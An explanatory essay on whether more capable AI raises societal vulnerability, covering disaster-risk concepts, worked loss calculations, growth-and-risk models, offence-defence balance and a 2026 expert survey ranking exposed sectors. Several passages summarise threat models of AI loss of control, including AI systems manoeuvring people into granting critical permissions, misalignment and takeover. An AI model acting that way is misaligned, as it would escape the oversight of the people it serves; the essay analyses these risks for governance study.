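# Does More Capable AI Make Society More Vulnerable, and Which Domains Are Most Exposed?

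## What vulnerability means and what is claimed about AI

Societal vulnerability to artificial intelligence (AI) is how easily events that AI causes or worsens can harm people, firms and public institutions. It is studied within AI governance, the field concerned with how societies can steer the technology, but most of its vocabulary comes from older research on floods, earthquakes and epidemics. General-purpose AI systems write text and software, answer expert questions and, as "AI agents", carry out tasks by running programs and using accounts themselves. People adopted these systems faster than they adopted the personal computer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the number of weekly users at 700 million or more.

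Some people conclude that this growth makes society easier to harm. The strong form of the claim is that more capable AI always leaves society more vulnerable. The weak form is that it does so unless institutions adapt fast enough. A single field in which AI improved and people became harder to harm would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to refute, perhaps too hard, because its defenders can say that institutions were slow if harm comes and quick if it doesn't. It is meaningful only if someone specifies in advance how fast institutions must adapt, and that speed is unlikely to be the same for a bank's software as for a labour market.

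Few writers hold the strong form without qualification. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) comes close. It argues that society's overall vulnerability rises with the AI capabilities that favour loss of control, meaning scenarios where people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. This leaves out much AI progress, such as better translation. The paper also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could get, enough access and skill to cause a loss of control as soon as some trigger occurs. People might create that state themselves, for instance by giving a system critical permissions in a high-stakes setting, or AI systems might manoeuvre them into it. Only the second route gives the strong form much support, because people can choose not to grant permissions.

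The weak form of the claim has more support. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. One of its precedents is British roads, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell without a ban on cars, though the improvement took deliberate effort, including speed limits and safety campaigns. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that delay also has political consequences, because governments that neglect resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from a shock, may have to fall back on more onerous and less effective measures. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives a similar warning about civilian agencies that cannot respond to AI-driven threats.

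It is unclear whether adaptation will keep up. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. They also see reason to expect too few of these measures, because most of the benefits go to people who don't pay for them.

### The vocabulary of disaster research

A hazard is an event or process that can do harm, such as a flood. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an online guide from the United Nations, counts human activities as hazards too, so a cyberattack or a wave of lay-offs qualifies. Exposure is how many people and assets the hazard can reach. A village with forty houses on a flood plain is more exposed than one with four. Sensitivity is how badly the hazard damages what it reaches. Mud-brick houses, for example, are more sensitive to flooding than stone ones.

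The villages can also differ in what they are able to do about flooding. Coping capacity is the ability to get through a flood with the skills and resources already at hand, such as boats and savings. The *Annex II Glossary* (2022) from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, limits the term to the short and medium term. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change so that the next flood does less harm, for example by rebuilding uphill. A village may have plenty of one and little of the other. Neighbours with boats may be able to rescue everyone each spring, even if the village can't move its houses out of the flood's reach.

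Disaster researchers insist on these distinctions because they show that people have some control over the outcome. In the United Nations' usage, which *How Hazards Turn Into Disasters* follows, a hazard becomes a disaster only when it hits a vulnerable system that cannot cope. People can therefore prevent a disaster even when a flood is unavoidable.

Researchers disagree about whether exposure is part of vulnerability. The UN disaster office's official definition, in UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), covers only the conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard. *Disaster Mental Health Risk Reduction* (Reifels and Dückers, 2023) sets out the same scheme, in which disaster risk depends separately on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. An older definition from the climate panel, quoted in *Governing for a Healthy Population*, made vulnerability depend on the stresses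 that reach a system as well as on its sensitivity and adaptive capacity.

The older, wider sense of vulnerability suits AI better because it includes exposure, which is often what changes first. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, argue that companies add to society's exposure simply by extending the reach of their AI products. In this sense, vulnerability is exposure and sensitivity minus coping and adaptive capacity. This is only loosely a subtraction, since savings and mud-brick construction, for example, have no common unit. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, nonetheless use indicators to apply a similar scheme to AI.

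Vulnerability in this sense describes society, not the AI system. Programmers also use the word for an error that an attacker can exploit, but "software flaw" is a clearer term for that, because a country with many software flaws may still recover very well from attacks.

### A stronger threat, a more vulnerable society, a larger loss

Easier attacks do not by themselves make society more vulnerable, nor does greater vulnerability by itself mean greater losses, though public argument about AI often assumes both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a working model of risk that separates threat, vulnerability and consequence, and a small calculation shows why that is wise.

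If a firm faces a 10% chance each year of an attack that stops its work for 30 days, at a cost of $1 million a day, its expected loss is $3 million a year (0.10 × 30 × $1 million). The expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage, which gives the average loss over many such years. If AI doubles the chance of an attack, but better backups let the firm recover in 10 days, the expected loss falls by a third, to $2 million a year (0.20 × 10 × $1 million).

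| Situation | Yearly chance of attack | Days stopped | Loss if attacked | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 30 | $30 million | $3 million |
| AI doubles the chance, old backups | 20% | 30 | $30 million | $6 million |
| AI doubles the chance, better backups | 20% | 10 | $10 million | $2 million |
| Better backups, no change in the threat | 10% | 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
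| AI defences halve the chance, manual skills fade | 5% | 90 | $90 million | $4.5 million |

The column for the loss if attacked measures the firm's vulnerability, which the attacker's new tools don't change. To break even against a doubled threat, the firm would have to cut its recovery time to 15 days. The row with better backups and no change in the threat shows that the improved firm would lose $1 million a year if attackers didn't have AI. AI therefore still costs it another $1 million a year, and the firm presumably paid for the backups too. Someone who says that AI has hurt the firm and someone who says that the firm is safer than it used to be can both be right, because the first is comparing the present with what it would be without AI and the second is comparing it with the past.

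In the last row, by contrast, AI-based monitoring stops half of the attacks, but the employees who knew how to run the plant by hand have retired, so a stoppage now lasts three months. The expected loss has risen by half even though the threat has fallen.

An expected loss also doesn't show whether the damage is spread out or comes all at once. Suppose there are a hundred firms like the one with better backups. If attacks strike them independently, about twenty firms a year lose $10 million each, or $200 million in all. If all hundred rely on the same supplier and go down together one year in five, the average is still $200 million a year, but the firms lose $1 billion at once. This is the danger of a shared weak point, a component or supplier that many organisations rely on. Recovery may also take longer than ten days, since the firms would be competing for the same repair crews. After Hurricane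 Sandy in 2012, as Bengio and colleagues recount, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work.

### Four routes from capability to vulnerability

The most familiar way AI can make society more vulnerable is by reducing the time and skill an attack takes. A fraudster who wanted a bookkeeper to pay a false invoice once had to study the firm, imitate a supplier's tone and write decent prose. AI can draft the same e-mail in seconds, and a thousand more for other bookkeepers. Strictly, this is a stronger threat, which need not make anyone more vulnerable. Vulnerability increases when it becomes worthwhile to attack people who were not targets before. A small firm that was never worth an afternoon of a fraudster's time is worth a few seconds, so it is now more exposed, although it has changed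 nothing.

Dependence on AI systems can make an organization vulnerable even without an attacker. Suppose that a dental practice lets an AI agent manage its appointments. Two years later, the receptionist who kept the paper diary has left, and when the service fails one morning, nobody knows which patients are due. Simons and colleagues describe such dependence as a background condition for later failures, which fits this case because nothing goes wrong while the dependence builds up. The practice took on some exposure when it subscribed and lost its coping capacity when the receptionist left.

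The loss of people's bargaining power is slower and harder to see. Suppose a freelance translator asks an old client for a better rate, and the client answers that a machine draft and an hour of correction would do. She accepts the old rate. No crime or breakdown has occurred, and she still has the work, but she saves less than she would have with a raise and would find it harder to get through an illness or drop a client who treats her badly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people who lose their jobs to AI could in principle receive more in compensation than they used to earn, which would cancel the financial harm. But somebody has to agree to pay that compensation, and workers whom employers need less are in a worse position to insist on it.

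Finally, AI can produce more submissions than institutions can check. Imagine a town parking office with two clerks that receives thirty appeals a week, because writing one takes an evening. Once a chatbot can draft an appeal in a minute, three hundred arrive, all polite and well argued. The clerks must either approve them unchecked or fall months behind, which also delays drivers with real grievances. Simons and colleagues make a related point that the need for human labour has held back harmful projects, including some that nobody meant to be harmful, and that people working together create friction that helps them notice mistakes. The effort of writing an appeal was friction of this kind, and it limited the number of appeals without the town having planned it or knowing about it.

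AI can also help the people on the receiving end. The clerks might use it to sort the appeals, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing phishing and repairing software flaws early among its defensive uses. More capable AI could therefore add to vulnerability, but showing that it does so in a particular field requires finding out which side gained more.

### Capability and diffusion

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well. Diffusion is the spread of that capability to more users, including hostile ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan places them at different stages of one process in *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, are a capability. A code editor built on such a model is a product, and early adoption begins when individuals make simple apps with it. He and Sayash Kapoor argue in the newsletter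 of the same name that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. A company develops a general-purpose model, and a criminal gains access to it and uses it to automate his messages. An employee of an arms manufacturer falls for one, which gives the criminal access to sensitive files about a weapon (the initial harm). He sells the files to a state that copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses (the impact). Even after the model has spread, the manufacturer can make its employees' contact details hard to find, train them to recognise such messages, or plant false documents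 among the real ones.

For most of society, how widely AI capabilities spread probably matters more than how advanced they are. When a dangerous capability spreads from one laboratory to ten thousand people, the risk depends on the worst of those people rather than on the laboratory's conduct. Falling costs make this spread more likely. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Safeguards offer limited protection because small teams with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often remove the safeguards cheaply.

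Defenders also benefit as AI spreads, but unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Fraudulent e-mails cross borders more easily than trained security teams do, so a country can face attacks well before it has the defences.

How quickly a capability spreads matters as much as how widely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers". She explains in *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a buffer is the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Society can use that time to prepare. The buffer is probably much longer for some uses than for others. Fraudsters, for example,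 have to do very little of the work that, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, will slow AI's effects on jobs, such as building products, reorganising firms and satisfying regulators.

The commentary in Lawfare objects that a focus on deployment misses some of the most serious future risks, which might come from systems that AI companies use only internally. Such a system may have wide permissions within the company even though it has not spread outside it.

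## General arguments that progress makes societies more or less vulnerable

The dispute over whether progress makes societies safer predates AI, and both sides have borrowed from earlier debates about weapons, pollution and wealth. Perhaps the best-known pessimistic argument is about invention in general.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, for moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people could not un-invent it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to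 produce, but this was luck rather than the result of anyone's caution.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from carrying out illegal plans, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He describes four ways technology could lead to such devastation.

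| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous damage | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
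| 0 | A technology that seems worth the risk has a hidden, fatal effect | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends heavily on how widely the means of destruction spread. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. If only a thousand specialists have the means, there is about a one in a thousand chance that any of them would do it, but if ten million people have the means, about ten of them would.

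Bostrom's hypothesis could be true even if most progress makes society safer, because it requires only one technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. It therefore supports only the weak form of the claim about AI, with better policing and global governance as the required adaptation. It is also hard to test, since the absence of such a technology so far could mean either that none exists or that civilisation has been lucky. Bostrom calls the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. His remedy is also risky, because a government could use the power to watch everyone to suppress its opponents.

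A society's vulnerability depends largely on how much damage one successful attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Better protection can end such a period of danger, so vulnerability depends on a society's defences as well as the weapons people can make.

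### Harms that accumulate

A catastrophe can develop gradually rather than come from a single invention. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative ones, where smaller harms weaken a society's resilience until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses this distinction and classifies gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence, as accumulative.

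*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related threat, in which AI causes several harms that do more damage together than they would separately. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital would kill 10 people in a normal week, and an epidemic would kill 20 if the hospital were working. If the attack came during the epidemic, together they might kill 50 people rather than 30. Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible, and deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Some protections also work against several kinds of harm, such as paper records and a spare generator, which can help a hospital during a cyberattack, a storm or a software failure.

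Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. If AI causes 10 units of damage a year and people repair half of the outstanding damage each year, the total levels off at 20 units. If they repair only a tenth, it levels off at 100. Steady harm can therefore cause collapse only if society's ability to repair it is already low or declining. Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest where AI harms the institutions that repair damage.

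Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect society to reach the "state of vulnerability" they introduced in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They think AI capabilities will probably keep improving, while companies and governments have growing economic and strategic reasons to use AI in complex, high-stakes work such as defence. This work requires giving AI systems broad permissions. Once systems have those permissions, a loss of control could result from misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or from an ordinary malfunction. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, because systems could still malfunction even if researchers solved misalignment.

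This conclusion depends on the word "never". A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a century, and that chance approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and precautions halve it every decade, the chance that a disaster ever occurs is about 18%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and their proposals, such as minimal permissions and emergency plans, are meant to keep the dangerous state from turning into a disaster. Commercial incentives may also be mixed, since a company that expects to pay for its AI system's mistakes has a reason to limit what the system can do.

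### Why richer societies might be safer

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that richer societies are safer. Wealth pays for sturdy buildings, medicine and reserves useful in almost any emergency. Trying to prevent every danger in advance can leave people poorer and less able to handle dangers nobody foresaw. The fall in deaths from natural disasters fits his argument well. By the World Meteorological Organization's count, weather disasters killed an average of more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s, although the world's population had grown considerably.

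Unlike storms, however, criminals study the defences against them. The same progress that pays for a bank's security staff may also give thieves better tools. A model of growth and risk therefore has to include technology's effect on both danger and protection, since it can increase both.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, do this for existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their model, technology (A) sets how much people could consume, and x is the share that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, through safety spending or bans on risky production. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

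d × A^α × x^β

where d is a constant. The exponent α is positive, so better technology raises the risk if x stays the same. The model also requires β to be larger than α, which means that safety measures are effective enough for a society to reduce its risk without consuming less. With α = 1 and β = 2, for instance, if technology doubles and the share consumed halves, people consume as much as before, but the risk falls by half (2 × ¼).

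Whether people make that sacrifice depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Poor societies in the model consume everything, and their risk rises with technology. As they get richer, an extra car or holiday matters less and the future is worth more, so they spend more on safety. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting indefinitely; otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually. Economists call the rise and fall in risk a Kuznets curve, and some also find one in pollution as countries get richer.

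In one example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's risk is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in roughly 25 years, and the chance of survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilisation would skip a decade of danger. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Stopping progress does not protect a society if dangerous technologies already exist. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise concludes from standard economic models that societies come to give safety more weight than growth.

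The most doubtful assumption is that a single planner chooses the best policy for everyone. An AI company that earns all the revenue from a risky product but bears little of the risk would sacrifice less than the planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* also says that a lack of coordination could prevent the turn. The model covers only existential catastrophe, and a society could get through the dangerous period but still lose a great deal to fraud or unemployment.

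Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example in which faster progress is fatal. Suppose that the yearly risk is proportional to technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time and the divisor represents safety measures that improve at a rate independent of technology. If technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, for instance as its square root, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total risk is infinite and survival is impossible. This is a precise version of the claim that AI makes society more vulnerable unless institutions adapt fast enough. Whether growth helps or is dangerous depends on whether it also speeds up protection or protection has to wait for legislation or training.

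The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies, since going faster may not reduce the number of risky experiments. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to frontier AI. Slowing down prolongs the danger from existing models and does not in itself make each new advance safer, so a delay is valuable only if people use it to make AI safer. In one scenario, a company does safety research first, then follows its original development schedule from a later start date. The risk of an irreversible loss of control is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on an assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

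### How slowly people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt, because people are slow to put new technology to use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. Factories, for example, became little more productive for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

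Caution also slows adoption where mistakes can be serious. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that comes too late to help warn that doctor. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to wait. Regulators can also learn from accidents, as they did after the "flash crash" of 2010, when they introduced new curbs on automated trading. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks.

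But criminals face few of these delays. A hospital that takes years to approve an AI diagnostic tool may take just as long to approve an AI security tool, so slow adoption could leave it more vulnerable. The extra time also helps little if nobody uses it to prepare.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

If both sides do adopt better AI, the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same advance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that more effort on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later.

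A simplified calculation illustrates their model of software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, x, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it has found and the defender has missed, which on average is 100 × x × (1 − x). That makes 9 flaws when x is 0.1, 25 when x is 0.5, and 9 again when x is 0.9. As x rises, the two sides at first find mostly different flaws, so the attacker can use more of them, but eventually the defender finds so many that few are left.

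The later improvement disappears if defenders find flaws but do not fix them, because the attacker can still use every flaw it finds. When x is 0.9, that is 90. The table also shows the results if defenders fix only some of the flaws they find.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes 80% | Fixes half | Fixes none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 50 |
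| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 90 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but in practice finding and fixing are separate jobs, often done by different people. Unless defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find, the number of unfixed flaws that attackers find never starts to fall, however good both sides become at finding them.

Having fewer usable flaws does not always make a system safe. If each side finds 99% of the flaws and the defender fixes all it finds, the attacker can expect to have about one left. The attacker has about a 63% chance of having at least one, which may be enough to break in. The simple model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

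Defenders benefit from the later stage only where they can cover nearly all the points of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall, since a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. They expect the same pattern in defence against drone swarms but probably not in missile defence. Defenders may be worse off in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model.

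Laws have flaws too, and legislators usually fix them more slowly than programmers fix software. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) describes an error in the American tax law of 2017 that gave some families of dead soldiers surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress took two years to repeal it. An AI system that found hundreds of tax loopholes would probably help tax avoiders long before it helped the treasury.

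*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, because the term has several meanings and the goal is to help defenders in any case. But the calculation is useful for choosing how to help them. A defender that already finds 90% of flaws but fixes only half of those would gain much more from extra repair staff than from a better search tool.

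### Ways to adapt, and the time available

Repairing flaws is only one way to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues group adaptations by where they interrupt the path from an AI capability to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. For example, terrorists might use AI to shut down a power grid. Governments could agree to prosecute hackers across borders (avoidance), grid operators could share information about attacks (defence), and engineers could prepare spare equipment and rapid repair plans (remedy).

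Modest measures of these three kinds can together greatly reduce the expected loss. If avoidance cuts the number of attempts by 30%, defence cuts the chance that each succeeds by 30%, and remedy cuts the damage from a success by 30%, only about a third of the expected loss remains (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). But remedy is of no use after human extinction, so protection against Bostrom's worst black balls would have to rely on avoidance and defence.

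Because all of this takes time, Toner emphasises the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads widely. She argues that governments cannot keep a capability scarce for long, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention points out that controlling even real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was feasible partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

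The flaw calculation shows how much a buffer can help defenders. If defenders get a better model first, they might find and fix 90 of the 100 flaws while attackers can still find only 50. Attackers would then have about 5 usable flaws, and about 9 once they got the same model. If attackers got the model first, they would have about 45. But defenders would gain nothing if they only listed flaws during the buffer and fixed none.

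Toner suggests that companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities, and that researchers could forecast those capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI takeover, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than people.

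## How 272 experts ranked the sectors

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries which parts of society AI makes easiest to harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the whole panel's ratings and the accompanying comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

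The study divides the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, and the economy into 14 sectors. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. For each risk, they rated the sectors' vulnerability from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Vulnerability combined sensitivity with exposure, which the study defined as how much an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them.

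Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median, the middle answer, and more than 60% were exactly on it. Suppose 100 experts rate banks' vulnerability to fraud. If 65 answer 5, 28 answer 4 and 7 answer lower, they have reached a consensus on 5. If 55 answer 5 and 45 answer 4, they haven't, even though every answer is within one point of the median. An appendix gives the second threshold as 50%, which would make the second case a consensus too.

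### The most and least vulnerable

Information, national security and finance came out on top. The table shows those three and four others.

| Sector | What it includes | Risks behind the score | Typical rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications, data processing | Disinformation, loss of privacy | 4–5 |
| National security | Armed forces | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks | 4–5 |
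| Finance and insurance | Banks, insurers, payment firms | Fraud, security flaws in AI systems, AI failures | Similarly high |
| Health care and social assistance | Hospitals, nursing homes, childcare | Loss of privacy, discrimination, overreliance on AI | 4 |
| Agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing | Farms, mines, factories | Discriminatory outputs, lost jobs | 2–3 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | Theatres, museums, casinos | Discriminatory outputs, lost jobs | 2–3 |
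| Accommodation, food and other services | Hotels, restaurants, hairdressers | Discriminatory outputs, lost jobs | 2–3 |

One expert said the top three sectors ranked highest because AI is already part of critical decisions there and a failure has large, immediate consequences. Another considered national security vulnerable both because enemies can attack it with AI and because its own AI systems could fail and set off an international crisis. The experts agreed much more about the top and bottom of the list than about the middle.

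The scale does little to separate the most serious risks. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) reused the ratings in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* and reported that finance had a median of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. These ratings suggest that finance is very vulnerable, but they don't help a bank decide which of the 17 risks to deal with first. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks rather than unique ones.

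The experts also rated groups of people and organisations. AI users and members of the public affected by AI decisions got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. AI developers typically got 3 or 4, since they face lawsuits, regulators and reputational damage but not the direct harm. Companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data got 2 for most risks, with exceptions such as cyberattacks and environmental harm.

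The experts put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, which is almost the reverse of how they ranked vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues point out that this split is normal in aviation and medicine too, where passengers and patients rely on engineers and manufacturers. But those industries have binding standards and liability rules that give the responsible companies a reason to be careful, and comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

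A sector's score can also hide who bears the loss. One expert said that a bank with a biased AI system is highly vulnerable, but the person it refuses a loan is extremely vulnerable and may never have used the system.

### The chance of a catastrophe

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts divided the points once for "business as usual", where nobody adds precautions specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts. The table shows the panel's average for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

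| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

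"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both categories.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or more, which is hard to believe for risks such as exposure to toxic content. One expert thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The low estimates may be inflated because the experts had to spread 100 points over five boxes and put a few in each by default.

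Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A simple calculation would treat the risks as independent. For example, if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

The threshold also covers very different disasters. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. In a pilot, the financial threshold was $10 billion, but the researchers raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of large financial losses for companies over a few years rather than mass death, and readers can't tell which from the averages.

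Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%, but with a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. The higher threshold must explain some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their peers.

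Saeri and colleagues reply that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. But the question they cite, from the website Metaculus, is weak support for a probability of a million deaths, because it is about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

The experts also lacked a common baseline. One asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. The example was a formula that estimates kidney function less accurately for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Dozens or hundreds of people may die each year as a result, but some of them might have died anyway if the alternative was an expensive blood test their insurance didn't cover. The probabilities are therefore best read as a measure of how worried these specialists are, not as frequencies or estimates of the harm AI adds.

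### What the ranking may miss

The sector ranking doesn't depend on the probabilities, but its definition of exposure leaves out AI-enabled attacks on organisations that don't use AI. An organisation counts as exposed if it uses AI or depends on it, and the lowest-ranked sectors use AI least. For example, an attacker using AI could disable the booking system of a hotel that uses none, and experts who followed the definition closely would have rated that hotel's exposure too low. Some may have read the definition more loosely, particularly when judging cyberattacks, so it is unclear how much this distorts the results.

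The sectors are also very broad. "Trade, transportation, and utilities" includes shoe shops, supermarkets, food warehouses, and power companies. It ranked outside the top three, so the sabotage of food refrigeration in Europe in 2026 is a useful test of the ranking.

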